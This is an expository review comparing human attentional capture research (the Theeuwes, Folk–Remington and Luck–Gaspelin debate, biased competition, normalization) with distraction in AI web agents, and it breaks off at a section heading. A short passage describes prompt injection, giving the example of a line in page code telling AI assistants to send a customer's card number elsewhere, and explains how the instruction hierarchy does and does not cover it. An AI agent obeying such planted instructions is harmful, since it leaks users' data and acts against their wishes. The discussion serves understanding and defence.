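# Salience Capture and Goal-Directed Attention in Learned Agents

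## What salience, goals and distraction mean in people and machines

Salience capture happens when something draws an observer off a task simply because it stands out. Goal-directed attention is the ability to pick out what the task needs and ignore the rest. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem later, for practical reasons. They build agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps by taking in a game, a screen or a web page and choosing what to do next. These agents learn their behaviour through training instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can look in the code to see which parts of a page will sway them.

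Suppose a user tells an agent to book the cheapest train from Linz to Vienna that arrives before noon on Friday. The railway's site lists the trains in a plain grey table, below a flashing red banner that offers a weekend in Venice for €49. The agent might click the banner, book the right train after a detour, book the wrong train without ever touching the banner, or carry on as if the banner were not there. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) tested a similar situation by having agents book holidays on a mock hotel-booking site with banner ads and other ads that blended into the ordinary listings.

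The Venice banner is a distractor, meaning any part of the input that the task does not require. Whether something is a distractor depends on the task. If the user had asked for a nice weekend away, the offer would be relevant and clicking on it would be sensible. Several of the requests Stöckl and Nitu gave their agents were this open ("Book me a nice holiday with my husband"), so a click on an ad does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

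Attentional capture is the selection of an item that the observer or agent has no task reason to select. In *Terms of debate* (2024), Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 21 attention researchers from rival camps, agreed on a slightly different definition: an involuntary shift of attention towards something that is not the target. "Involuntary" means little for a program, so the test for machines has to be whether the agent had a task reason to select the item.

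The same group distinguish capture from what they call filtering costs, where a distractor slows a person down without drawing their attention. The same distinction applies to agents. If the agent clicks the banner, it has selected the banner. If it only takes longer or books the wrong train, the cause could be either capture or a filtering cost, and the final booking alone doesn't show which. To tell whether the banner had any effect, one needs a clean condition, which is the same task on the same page without the banner. Resistance to distraction is then the degree to which performance stays the same when distractors are added.

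### Salience, and the circle to avoid

Salience is how much an item stands out from its surroundings, regardless of the task. Liesefeld and colleagues define it as local feature contrast, which is a difference from the neighbours in colour, orientation or another simple property. Salience is therefore a matter of degree and relative to the surroundings, so a red banner has little of it on a red page. It also depends on more than the size of the physical difference. People find a line tilted by 18 degrees among upright lines more easily than an upright line among tilted ones, though the angle between them is the same.

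Inferring salience from its supposed effect makes an explanation circular. If the only evidence that a banner was salient is that the agent clicked it, nothing could disprove the claim that the agent clicked it because it was salient. *The Role of Salience in the Suppression of Distracting Stimuli*, by Stilwell, Adams and colleagues, describes the same problem in research on people. Whenever someone successfully ignores a bright object, a defender of automatic capture can reply that the object was not salient enough, and no result can refute that reply without a separate measure of salience.

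The experimenters measure salience before testing distraction. They show a display for a fraction of a second, cover it with a pattern, and ask whether one item had an odd colour. A right answer shortens the next exposure and a wrong answer lengthens it, until the procedure finds the exposure at which the person is correct about 75 per cent of the time. The shorter that exposure, the more salient the item. The same people then do a different task in which they have to ignore the odd-coloured item.

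Some other measures of salience are closer to circular. Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024), in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase*, measure salience by how fast the eyes reach a signal, which is already an effect on attention. They argue that they need this measure only to compare sights with sounds, and that they set contrast and loudness, both physical quantities, in advance. This defence is fair, but it depends on having those quantities. Liesefeld and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed measure and that it is unclear whether the behavioural methods agree with one another.

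For an agent, the equivalent would be to compute, before observing its behaviour, how much the banner's colours differ from those around it or how many pixels change from one frame to the next. Size is separate from salience, since a video playing behind a game may fill most of the image without standing out, and a thousand words of irrelevant text may also be inconspicuous.

### Goals, habits and the word "top-down"

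Goal-directed control is the selection of information according to the current task. Many authors call it top-down control, which has caused confusion. Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, point out that perception researchers traditionally use "top-down" for any influence of context, learning or expectation, most of which is involuntary. This report uses the term only for the influence of the current task. That excludes habits left over from earlier experience, which psychologists class as selection history. For example, an agent whose training rewarded clicks on the largest button may keep clicking the largest button because of that training, rather than because of the button's salience or the user's goal.

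Gaspelin and Luck point out that a goal can itself cause unhelpful capture. When a person is searching for a red object, an irrelevant red object can catch their eye because they are primed to notice red. They didn't intend this, but it wouldn't have happened without the goal. For the booking agent, the analogous distractor is a Saturday fare from Linz to Vienna, with the right cities, the right layout and a low price. Machine-learning researchers call a distractor built to resemble the required material a hard negative.

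A simple way to look for goal-directed control in an agent is to keep the page fixed and change the instruction. If the user now asks for the Saturday train and the agent moves to the Saturday row, the task is controlling what the agent selects.

### What the agent receives

Reinforcement learning from pixels is the older design. At each step, a neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers and outputs an action, such as moving a joystick. The environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nothing labels the pixels that matter. If a film plays behind the game, thousands of numbers irrelevant to the task change at every step, and the network can learn to ignore them only from the reward.

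Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as lists of numbers. Models that accept pictures turn patches of the image into similar lists. Training teaches the model to predict the next token from those before it, and further training teaches it to follow requests. The model's context is everything it can draw on at one moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any page or document added to it. The model receives the request for the Vienna train and the text of the Venice offer as tokens in one sequence, whereas a person keeps the errand in memory and sees the page.

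A language model becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it use tools, such as a browser, and runs it in a loop. Stöckl and Nitu describe the loop in OpenAI's browser agent Operator as cycles of perceiving the page, planning and acting, which continue until the task is complete. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalize this loop in *Caution for the Environment*. At step *t*, the agent has a goal *g* and a screen state *s*, and uses them to produce an action, which changes the screen for step *t* + 1. They divide the screen's contents into those useful for the goal and irrelevant ones that may suggest another target, then classify each action as faithful, distracted or invalid. One stray click can matter a great deal in such a loop, because the agent must then choose its next action from a different page, such as a holiday site.

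Agents differ in the input they receive. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, distinguish agents that work from screenshots from agents that work from the Document Object Model, the tree of labelled elements that a browser builds from a page's code. A purely pictorial ad, with no text or label in the code, is effectively invisible to the second kind, but such an agent can receive hidden or off-screen text that a human visitor would not notice. An agent that takes occasional still screenshots captures a flashing banner in one phase at a time, so it may miss the flashing itself. A salience measure for an agent therefore has to start from that agent's input, because how the page looks to a person can be a poor guide.

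### What an attention weight is

Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which each token's representation takes in information from other tokens. An attention weight is the number by which the network scales what token *i* takes from token *j*:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ (the "query") and kⱼ (the "key") are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the two tokens. Their product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when large numbers in the same positions match in sign. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights over all available tokens *m* add up to one. Together, these two steps are called the softmax. For example, two tokens with scaled scores of 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The network multiplies each token's "value", a third list of numbers, by its weight and adds up the results. Because the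 weights must add up to one, every extra token takes some weight from the others. A large model repeats this calculation in many layers, each with many units called heads that run in parallel.

Psychologists use "attention" to describe something observable in the person as a whole, such as looking at an item or responding faster to a dot where it appeared, whereas an attention weight belongs to one head in one layer of a network. The weight can be high while the value it multiplies is close to zero, so that almost nothing passes through, and later layers may cancel what does. Because a head's weights must add up to one, some position has to receive weight even when none holds useful information. By the middle of the network, the position that began as the word "Venice" also holds information from many other tokens, so a large weight on that position doesn't reflect the banner alone.

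A high attention weight can even be part of how a network ignores something. To pass over an advertisement, the network has to register in some way that it is one, which takes information from the advertisement's tokens. High attention weights on an advertisement are therefore weak evidence of capture until someone shows that the agent's choice depended on them.

### Distraction, deception and usurped authority

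An agent can leave its task for three kinds of reasons, which call for quite different remedies. The division below is provisional, and researchers often group all three under one heading.

In distraction, the material is irrelevant. The Venice offer may be honest, but the agent is wrong to act on it at all. Deception relies on false material. If the site lists a train that does not exist, the agent that books it was attending to the right part of the page but believed something untrue. Usurped authority usually takes the form of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. For example, a line in the page's code might tell AI assistants to send the customer's card number to some address. The line need not be conspicuous or, strictly speaking, false, but whoever wrote it has no right to give the agent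 orders.

Whether a failure counts as distraction depends on the agent's mistake, not on the motives of whoever wrote the page. Ma and colleagues study screens where nobody is malicious and count every departure from the goal as distraction. In one scene, a pop-up box suggests another action, which fits the narrow sense of distraction. In another, they add a fabricated entry to a list of search results, which is closer to deception. In a third, chat messages spell out steps towards a different goal, and the agent's mistake is largely about whose instructions to follow. A single distraction rate averaged over such scenes would combine three kinds of mistake.

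Developers' main defense against usurped authority is the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system, developer, user and tool messages have descending authority when they conflict. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the developer message comes from whoever built the application. A tool message is whatever a tool returns, including the text of a web page, and it counts as untrusted. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a procedure. The system message narrows the set of all responses the model could give, then the developer message narrows it further, followed by the user message and the tool message. The model ignores any instruction that would leave the set empty.

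Taken literally, the procedure only settles conflicts between instructions. If the railway's page instructs assistants to sign the customer up for a newsletter, and no higher message bears on newsletters, there is no conflict and the assistant signs the customer up. The procedure also doesn't address plain distraction, since an offer of a weekend in Venice contains no instruction to overrule. Adverts do tend to end in "Book now", though, which is grammatically an order, and an agent has to work out that the order isn't addressed to it.

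### Three readings of the machine evidence

On one reading, whatever dominates an agent's input through contrast, movement or size captures its attention. A bigger or brighter distractor should then harm performance more, largely regardless of the task.

Another reading is that agents are misled by material that looks like what the task requires or sounds like the user who set it. If so, the Saturday fare should be much more likely to mislead them than the flashing banner, which should be fairly harmless.

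The remaining interpretation is that capture is uncommon because trained models mostly follow the task. Their more common fault would be focusing too narrowly. They would fail to report or act on important off-task information, such as a notice that Friday's trains are cancelled, even though they can detect it when asked openly.

Psychologists had debated whether salient things capture human attention automatically for more than 25 years when *Progress toward resolving the attentional capture debate* appeared. Nobody has argued the machine readings against each other in this way. They have to be assembled from separate papers on games, text and web pages, few of which use the psychologists' labels. A paper that supports the first reading may neither mention nor measure salience.

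They disagree on three points. The first is whether a distractor does harm inside the network by drawing away attention weight, or does it later, when the model has recognized it as a distractor and acts on it anyway. The second is whether training can produce resistance to distractors unlike those in the training set. The third is whether resistance to distraction is a separate capability that can be measured apart from general ability. A stronger model will usually book more of the right trains with or without the banner, so one cannot tell from a high score on the cluttered page alone whether it came from resistance to distraction or from general ability.

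## Three accounts of when salient things capture human attention

Psychologists have three main accounts of attentional capture. Jan Theeuwes argues that the most salient item in view draws attention first, whatever the person is looking for. Charles Folk and Roger Remington argue that an item captures attention only if it shares a property with what the person is looking for. Steven Luck and Nicholas Gaspelin argue that salient items always produce a signal that pulls at attention, but that people can learn to suppress it. Each account was developed around its own laboratory task, and each task tends to give results that support its account, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted.

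### The additional-singleton task

In *Perceptual selectivity for color and form*, Theeuwes (1992) had people search for a green circle among green squares and report the orientation of a line inside the circle. Some trials also included a red item. Psychologists call an item with a unique feature a singleton. The circle is a singleton because of its shape, and the red item is an additional singleton because of its color, so this is called the additional singleton task.

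The person has to attend to the circle to read the line, so slower responses when the red item is present may mean that attention went to the red item first and reached the circle late. Responses were slower, even after long practice with the same target. How well people could ignore the extra item depended on which difference was easier to see. An odd colour interfered with the search for an odd shape, and the reverse could also happen.

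In *Direct Evidence for Active Suppression of Salient-but-Irrelevant Sensory Inputs*, Gaspelin, Leonard and Luck (2015) measured the effect in a version of the task with 24 students and six shapes. The students took 65 milliseconds longer on average to respond when one shape had a different colour (739 milliseconds) than when all the shapes had the same colour (674 milliseconds). Their error rate rose from 3.4 to 5.1 per cent.

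Theeuwes has a strong case because the red item is never the target and people know what they are looking for, so they have every reason to ignore it. He concluded in 1993 that the most salient item "is selected irrespective of the intentions of the subject". He allowed one exception, that a person already attending to one part of the display may escape capture by things outside it. That exception has since become central to his position.

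A slower response doesn't prove capture, though. Hickey, McDonald and Theeuwes (2006) explain that an extra salient item might just make the display take longer to process before attention moves anywhere, which would be a filtering cost. Their brain recordings, however, suggested that attention did shift towards the odd-coloured item.

Bacon and Egeth raised a different difficulty in 1994. Someone who has to find the one odd shape can do so by looking for anything odd, including a red item. They mixed several shapes into some displays, so that people had to look for the circle itself. The red item then stopped slowing people down, even on trials where the circle was the only odd shape.

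Theeuwes replied in 2004 that the mixture of shapes had made the red item less salient, because an item stands out less among neighbours that differ from one another. He added circles to displays in which people searched for a diamond among squares and hexagons. This made the displays more uniform, and the odd colour captured attention again, even though people still had to look for one particular shape.

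### The spatial-cueing task

Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, presented the distractor, a cue, before the search display. In the usual form of their task, the person looks at the centre of a screen with four positions around it. The cue flashes at one position, and a moment later the target appears at one of the four. The cue does not predict where the target will appear, so the person has no reason to attend to it. If responses are still slower when the cue and target appear at different positions, the cue probably drew attention to its own position.

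The experimenters varied whether the cue shared the property that distinguished the target. In their first experiment, the cue was an abrupt onset, something that suddenly appears. A misplaced onset slowed people searching for a target that also appeared suddenly, but not people searching for a target by its colour. In the second experiment, the cue stood out by its colour, and a misplaced cue slowed the search for colour targets more than the search for onsets.

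Folk and colleagues explain this pattern by attentional control settings. A setting is a readiness to select anything that has the target's property, including a useless cue. The argument is strong because the same cue captured attention in one task but not in another. Its physical salience was the same both times, so salience alone can't explain the difference. This is like keeping the railway's page fixed and changing what the user asks for.

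Later work in this tradition found that people can adopt settings for a single hue, for oddness in general, for a relation between features, or even for the meaning of a picture. The account also explains the additional-singleton result, since a person who prepares for anything odd will also select an odd colour.

Abrupt onsets, or items that appear suddenly, were the hardest case for Folk and Remington's account. In *Stimulus-Driven Attentional Capture and Attentional Control Settings*, Yantis (1993) defended earlier experiments in which such items captured attention even though suddenness had nothing to do with the target, while items with an odd colour or brightness did not. He suggested that salient things capture attention automatically when the observer is in a neutral state, with no particular attentional setting.

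The account has a weakness similar to the circularity of salience. Experimenters usually cannot check which setting a person has adopted, so when a supposedly irrelevant item captures attention, a defender can always say that the task encouraged a setting for it. For instance, the whole display appears suddenly in most search tasks, so people may well be set for sudden appearances even though no one asked them to be.

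Theeuwes explained the cueing results as rapid disengagement. Because the cue comes before the target, attention might go to the cue and return quickly enough to leave no trace in the response. As evidence against this, Gaspelin and Luck cite an experiment by Chen and Mordkoff, who showed the cue and the search items at the same time. This left no time for attention to return, yet salient cues that didn't match the target still had no effect.

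### The capture-probe task

In 2010 Sawaki and Luck proposed a hybrid, the signal suppression hypothesis. A salient item automatically generates an "attend-to-me" signal, as Theeuwes would expect, but people can suppress the signal before attention moves, which prevents capture.

Response times are a poor test of this idea. If an odd-coloured item has no effect on them, people may have suppressed it or may just have given it no special treatment. Gaspelin, Leonard and Luck therefore devised a task that measures how much processing each item receives. On 70 per cent of trials, people do an ordinary search for a target shape and report which side of it a small dot is on. On the rest, the shapes appear for 200 milliseconds and then a letter appears on each for 100 milliseconds. Everything then disappears, and people click on all the letters they remember. They report fewer than two on average,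 so the letters they report give an idea of where their attention went.

If the odd-coloured item captures attention, people should report its letter more often than the letters on other distractors. If they are indifferent to it, they should report its letter as often as the others. They should report its letter less often than the others only if they suppress the item.

In the first experiments, the target was whichever shape was unique, so people could find it by looking for anything odd. In the later experiments, each person looked for one fixed shape among a mixture, which discourages that strategy. The table shows the share of letters people recalled when an odd-coloured item was present, and the accompanying change in search time.

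| Search task | Letter on odd-coloured item | Letter on other distractors | Change in search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unique shape, six items | 26.6% | 14.7% | 65 ms slower |
| One fixed shape, six items | 9.6% | 15.4% | 11 ms faster (not significant) |
| One fixed shape, four items | 15.5% | 27.9% | 22 ms faster |
| One fixed shape, four items, letters shown at once | 24.2% | 32.6% | 17 ms faster |

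The top row shows that the measure works, because all three camps expect capture in that task. People also recalled the target's letter less often when the odd-coloured item was present (48.7 per cent, against 60.9 without it), as expected if that item had taken attention from the target. In the other three rows, the odd-coloured item scored below the ordinary distractors. The result in the bottom row is hard to explain by rapid disengagement, because the letters appeared together with the shapes and stayed for only 100 milliseconds before a mask replaced them. That left very little time for attention to visit the odd item and leave again.

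Eye movements give a similar result. In a 2017 experiment by the same three researchers, people's first glance landed on the odd-coloured item less often than on the average ordinary distractor. This held even for the fastest glances, at around 175 milliseconds.

The letter reports have another possible explanation, because the ordinary distractors share the target's colour. If people boost that colour, they will recall more letters from the ordinary distractors, and the odd distractor will look suppressed by comparison even if it isn't. Gaspelin, Leonard and Luck acknowledged this possibility and pointed out that boosting and suppression could operate together. Later experiments suggest they do. Chang and Egeth added other colours to the letter displays as a neutral comparison, and found both a boost for the target's colour and a reduction for the odd distractor's.

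### What people learn from earlier trials

Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued in 2012 that the division into goal-driven and salience-driven attention fails because it leaves out what people have learned from experience, and they proposed selection history as a third influence. *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression uncovered by probing the hidden attentional priority map* describes the resulting model, in which goals, salience and selection history together give each location a priority, and attention goes to the location with the highest priority.

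Value-driven capture is a well-known example. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) first paid people for finding targets in certain colours. The same people then searched, without payment, for the shape that differed from the others, and colour was irrelevant. They were slower when a distractor had a colour that had previously earned them a high payment, although the distractor was not especially salient and matched nothing in the current task.

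Experience can also make people less distractible. When a distractor appears much more often in one location than in others, people come to suppress that location, and a distractor there captures less attention. Wang and Theeuwes found that people also become slower to find the target when it appears in the suppressed location, and that the effect weakens with distance from it. This suggests that people learn to neglect the location, whatever appears there. Actively trying to suppress the location did not produce the effect.

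People can also learn to suppress particular colours. A distractor in a new colour captures attention at first, but people suppress it after seeing that colour over a number of trials. The target's colour stays the same throughout, so a boost for the target can't easily explain the change. Telling people the distractor's colour in advance does not produce this suppression, since the distractor still captures attention when the experimenter announces a different colour to avoid before each trial. Some more recent experiments suggest that people can eventually learn to ignore colours that stand out in general, including ones they could not have predicted.

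Frequency also matters for sudden appearances. Folk and Remington found in 2015 that these abrupt onsets captured attention when they were rare but not when they were common. They attributed this to brain mechanisms that respond to novelty and habituate quickly. Some of what looks like suppression in other tasks may also be habituation, with people simply responding less to what they have seen many times.

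### What the opposing camps agreed

In *Progress toward resolving the attentional capture debate* (2021), Luck, Gaspelin, Folk, Remington and Theeuwes set out where they agreed and where they still differed. They agreed that certain salient items, such as abrupt onsets and uniquely coloured objects, automatically generate a priority signal and capture attention if the person has no relevant control setting. They also agreed that a suitably prepared person can avoid capture by a salient singleton.

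Folk and Remington no longer claim that an item can capture attention only if it matches a setting. They now accept Yantis's suggestion that salience alone can capture attention when there is no setting or only a weak one. Theeuwes no longer claims that where people are attending is the only part of their state that affects the first shift of attention. He accepts that learning can reduce the pull of salient items at particular locations before they appear, and that some control over features is possible when salience is low. He still denies that such control can overcome moderate or high salience.

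Gaspelin and Luck first thought that people suppress the attend-to-me signal itself, in which case the distractor's colour shouldn't matter. They changed their view when it turned out that people could suppress a distractor only if its colour was at least roughly predictable. They now think people suppress a particular feature before the brain works out what is salient, though newer findings about unpredictable colours leave this unsettled. Gaspelin and Luck also doubt that an explicit goal can produce the suppression without experience from earlier trials, whereas Folk and Remington believe that it can.

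Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. All sides accept that people can suppress odd-coloured items in small displays where nothing is very salient, but Theeuwes would say that such displays contain hardly any signal to suppress. Lamy (2021), in *The attentional capture debate: the long-lasting consequences of a misnomer*, complains that the joint paper glosses over important differences and too often relies on net effects, such as whether a distractor slowed people overall, instead of examining how the effect changes as the experimenter varies the factor in question. The complaint seems fair, because a net effect of zero could come from an item that doesn't attract attention at all, or from capture on some trials and suppression on others.

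The debate came to centre on the number of items in the display. Wang and Theeuwes repeated the capture-probe task in 2020 with displays of four, six and ten items. With four, they found the same suppression as Gaspelin and his colleagues. With six they found none, and with ten the odd-coloured item captured attention. An odd colour stands out more in a larger, denser display, so they concluded that suppression works only on items that are not really salient.

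*Progress and Remaining Issues*, Gaspelin and Luck's reply to sixteen commentaries on the joint paper, describes a flaw in that experiment. With ten items, people recall so few letters from the ordinary distractors that recall from the odd-coloured one could hardly be lower. Stilwell and Gaspelin corrected for this and found suppression with ten and even thirty items, including with Wang and Theeuwes's own displays. This is strong evidence against a simple limit on display size. The 2015 experiment had also already found suppression with six items, where Wang and Theeuwes found none.

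### Eimer's objection

Eimer (2021), in *Why signal suppression cannot resolve the attentional capture debate*, accepts much of the evidence for suppression but objects that it comes from the wrong task. Theeuwes's evidence comes mainly from additional singletons, and Folk and Remington's comes mainly from cues. Suppression could reconcile them only if people also suppressed the mismatched cues that fail to capture their attention, and Eimer finds almost no sign that they do. Mismatched cues usually do not produce the brain signal that researchers associate with suppression. However, Oxner, van Moorselaar and colleagues, in *A Flash in the Pan*, dispute that the early form of this signal shows suppression.

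Eimer's best evidence is an experiment by Lien, Ruthruff and Johnston in which the target's colour switched every second trial. A cue in the current target colour captured attention, but after a switch, a cue in the previous trial's target colour did not. Eimer argues that suppressing a colour requires repeated exposure, possibly over hundreds of trials, so people could not have built up and dropped the suppression that fast. He concludes that preparing for the new target must have been enough to stop the old colour from capturing attention. Folk and Remington cite the same experiment as evidence that goals can directly inhibit a feature from one trial to the next. The experiment fits both readings because it shows that the old colour stopped capturing attention, but not whether it was inhibited.

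Eimer also doubts that suppression of features is much use outside the laboratory, where people rarely meet the same distractor hundreds of times. Gaspelin and Luck, however, describe suppression that needs far less exposure, building up over several trials. Work by Eimer's group suggests that people may be somewhat strategic about when they suppress a distractor. The odd-coloured item captured their attention when the search display stayed on the screen until they responded, but brain recordings showed suppression of the same item when the display lasted only 200 milliseconds and attending to the wrong item would have made them miss the target.

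Gaspelin and Luck concede that there is little evidence for suppression in cueing tasks. This means their account cannot fully explain how people avoid capture, though it remains fairly plausible for distractors that appear alongside the target.

### The attentional-window dispute

Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, offers another explanation of why people sometimes resist salient distractors. He compares attention to a window that can be wide or narrow. When the target is hard to find, people narrow the window and inspect the items one by one or a few at a time. Salient things outside the window don't capture their attention, so people don't need to suppress them. When the target itself is salient, people take in the whole display at once, and a salient distractor will capture their attention.

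He argues that the experiments that support suppression used the kind of search that narrows the window. A mixture of shapes makes the target hard to spot, so people had to search at least partly item by item. This would also explain why, in the table above, people were slightly faster when an odd-coloured item was present. If they can rule that item out by its colour, a display of four leaves only three items to inspect.

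But to skip the odd-coloured item without inspecting it, people must already have some information about colour from outside the window. Critics call this the guidance problem. They argue that if there is enough information about features to guide the search, there should also be enough for salience to have its effect. Theeuwes notes that signal suppression has many parallels with older models in which a quick analysis of the whole scene guides a slower search. But borrowing from those models brings his own account closer to his opponents', because using colour to steer away from an item is very similar to suppressing it.

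Gaspelin and Luck's eye-movement work contains a more direct test. When no odd colour was present, people's eyes took almost the same time to reach the target whether they were looking for one particular shape or for whichever shape was unique. If the first task had made them search item by item through a narrow window, it should have taken longer. Yet when an odd-coloured item was present, they suppressed it in the first task and were captured by it in the second. Theeuwes replies that attention can move without the eyes, so the item could have briefly captured attention even when people didn't look at it. This is true but doesn't explain the nearly equal search times.

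Researchers still disagree about why capture happens when the target is salient. Theeuwes attributes it to people taking in the whole display, while Luck and Gaspelin think people are looking for anything odd. To separate these explanations, an experiment needs a target that stands out strongly, a task that still forces people to look for its particular shape, and enough trials with the same distractor colour for suppression to develop. The 1992 experiment had a salient target and long practice, but it did not stop people from looking for any odd item.

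The evidence for suppression looks stronger for now, at least for odd colours, because suppression held up in the large displays where it should have failed. Abrupt onsets may be different. They tend to capture attention more strongly than odd colours, and the joint paper left open whether people can suppress them.

### Measuring salience without its effect

All of these arguments depend on how salient the distractor was, which nobody measured for most of the experiments. Gaspelin and Luck admit that researchers have usually designed salient items by intuition about what "pops out" of a display. Theeuwes can therefore explain any failure to capture attention by saying that the distractor wasn't salient enough.

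One remedy is to show that the same item captures attention under other conditions, and Gaspelin and Luck rely on this heavily. In the 2015 study, the odd colour captured attention when people looked for any unique shape, but those displays were also more uniform, so the odd colour may have stood out more in them. Odd colours also capture attention when people can't predict which colour will be odd. This evidence is more convincing because the displays can stay the same in every other respect. Even so, this method infers salience from capture. It shows that an item is salient enough to capture attention sometimes, but gives no scale for comparing it with other items.

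Another option is to use computer models of salience, which calculate how much each part of an image differs from its surroundings, without reference to anyone's behaviour. Chang, Niebur and Egeth applied models that do well on artificial displays to the kind of four-item display that Theeuwes considers too weak, and the models rated the odd-coloured item as quite salient. This result counts against his view. But each model has a theory of salience built into it, and as Gaspelin and Luck note, its scores may not match what people perceive.

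The exposure-time method of Stilwell, Adams and colleagues avoids that problem because it measures human perception directly, in a separate task. But people in that task are trying to detect an odd colour, so the result reflects how easily someone can see the item when looking for it. It is an open question whether this is also what determines how strongly the item draws the attention of someone looking for something else.

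## How the brain gives task goals priority over salient input

Reaction times and letter reports show where attention ended up but not how the brain directed it there, so neuroscientists record from single neurons in monkeys and from electrodes on the human scalp. These recordings support a fairly simple account of how a task can outweigh a salient distractor, but it is much less clear from them whether the brain suppresses such distractors.

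### Competition inside a receptive field

A neuron in the visual system responds only to things in one region of the view, its receptive field, and responds more to some things than to others. In V4, an area that processes colour and shape, a receptive field can be about 5 degrees wide, roughly the width of three fingers held at arm's length, so in a cluttered scene it will contain several objects. In *Neural mechanisms of selective visual attention*, Desimone and Duncan (1995) proposed the theory of biased competition, in which objects compete for representation in many brain areas at once and signals from the current task bias the competition towards the objects that matter.

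Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, reviews recordings from macaques that show task goals changing how neurons respond to the same stimuli. One example is a V4 neuron that fires fast for a red vertical bar and slowly for a green horizontal one. When both bars are in its receptive field and the monkey is attending to neither, the neuron fires at about the average of the two rates. If the monkey is searching for the red bar, the neuron fires fast, almost as if the green bar were absent. If the monkey is searching for the green bar, it fires slowly, as if the red bar were absent. The bars are the same each time, so the difference must come from the task. Attention can't simply be increasing the neuron's response, because the neuron fires less when the monkey attends to the green bar than when it attends to neither.

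The in-between firing rate may be an average of alternating responses to each object rather than a true blend. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* presents evidence that a neuron responds to one object at a time and switches between them. This could fit biased competition if the task changed how often the neuron responded to each object.

### The normalization model

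Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, turned the competition into a formula. Leaving out a threshold for firing, a neuron's response is

R = (A × E) / (S + σ)

E is the drive the neuron receives from the stimuli in its receptive field. A is the attentional gain, which is above 1 for neurons that represent task-relevant stimuli and 1 for the rest. S is the suppressive drive, which pools A × E over many neurons with other preferences and nearby receptive fields. The constant σ sets how strong a stimulus must be to produce half the maximum response. Because the gain is applied before the division, attending to an object strengthens the responses of neurons that prefer it and increases the suppression of the others.

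Suppose a neuron responds only to the red bar and can fire at most 100 times a second. Each bar has a strength of 1, σ is 0.2, and attention triples a bar's strength. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the recordings.

| In the receptive field | Calculation | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Red bar alone | 100 × 1 / (1 + 0.2) | 83 |
| Both bars, neither attended | 100 × 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2) | 45 |
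| Both bars, red attended | 100 × 3 / (3 + 1 + 0.2) | 71 |
| Both bars, green attended | 100 × 1 / (1 + 3 + 0.2) | 24 |
| Green bar three times as strong, neither attended | 100 × 1 / (1 + 3 + 0.2) | 24 |
| Green bar three times as strong, red attended | 100 × 3 / (3 + 3 + 0.2) | 48 |

The fourth and fifth rows are identical because, in this model, attending to an object has the same effect as raising its contrast, so an attended distractor suppresses the neuron just as a strong one does. The last row shows that a goal can offset a strong distractor, but only if the gain is large enough. Strength here means contrast with the background, so the example doesn't cover an object that stands out only for its odd colour.

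The same formula explains why attention helps most with faint objects. When a red bar appears alone at a strength of 0.1, attention raises the rate from 33 to 60 spikes a second. At full strength, attention raises the rate only from 83 to 94. Some laboratories had found that attention worked like extra contrast, as it does here, and others that it multiplied responses by a fixed factor. Reynolds and Heeger showed that the model can produce either result, depending on the size of the stimulus and how widely attention is spread.

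This flexibility is also a weakness. As Reynolds and Heeger acknowledge, most experiments did not fully control how subjects spread their attention, so a modeller may be able to choose a spread afterwards that fits the data. Attentional control settings have the same problem. The model is deliberately abstract about which circuits perform the division. A later version, in *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*, lets the strength of suppression differ between locations and fits recordings with stimuli both inside the receptive field and around it.

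### Where the task signal comes from

The normalization model assumes an attentional gain without explaining its source. Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed a source in 2001. In their account, the prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the rules for reaching it. This activity strengthens the pathways elsewhere in the brain that serve the goal.

In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "RED" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is the stronger habit, so without help the person would say "red". Prefrontal activity that represents the instruction supports the weaker colour-naming pathway until that pathway determines the response. The prefrontal cortex doesn't name the colour itself, and its support is hardly needed when the habitual response is already correct.

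Neural recordings give direct evidence that the brain keeps a target active before a search. In an experiment by Chelazzi and colleagues that Woodman describes, monkeys saw a picture of the target, then a blank screen, and then the search display about three seconds after the picture. Neurons in the temporal lobe that were tuned to the target kept firing at a raised rate while the screen was blank. People show a comparable signal in scalp recordings, but it disappears within about five trials if they keep searching for the same target, even as they get faster. Long-term memory seems to take over. Goal-directed control in the strict sense may therefore last only a few trials, after which similar behaviour depends on something closer to selection history.

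### The priority map

The brain has to combine salience and relevance before attention can move. The leading proposal is that it does this in a priority map, a representation of the visual field in which activity at each location encodes that location's priority. Many authors, including Woodman, call this a saliency map, which is confusing because salience is only one of its inputs.

Woodman names three regions that appear to work this way: the frontal eye field (FEF) in the prefrontal cortex, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in the parietal lobe, and the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex. Neurons in the FEF mostly lack the colour and shape preferences of neurons in visual areas. They respond to almost anything in their receptive field, and more strongly if it is conspicuous or relevant.

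There is also causal evidence for the FEF's role in attention. When experimenters stimulate it with a weak electric current, attention shifts to a particular location and responses in V4 change. Nobody knows why three regions have such similar functions. Parietal areas may contribute more of the salience signal and frontal areas more of the goal signal, or the duplication may preserve the function if one region is injured.

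### Two networks, and the value of interruption

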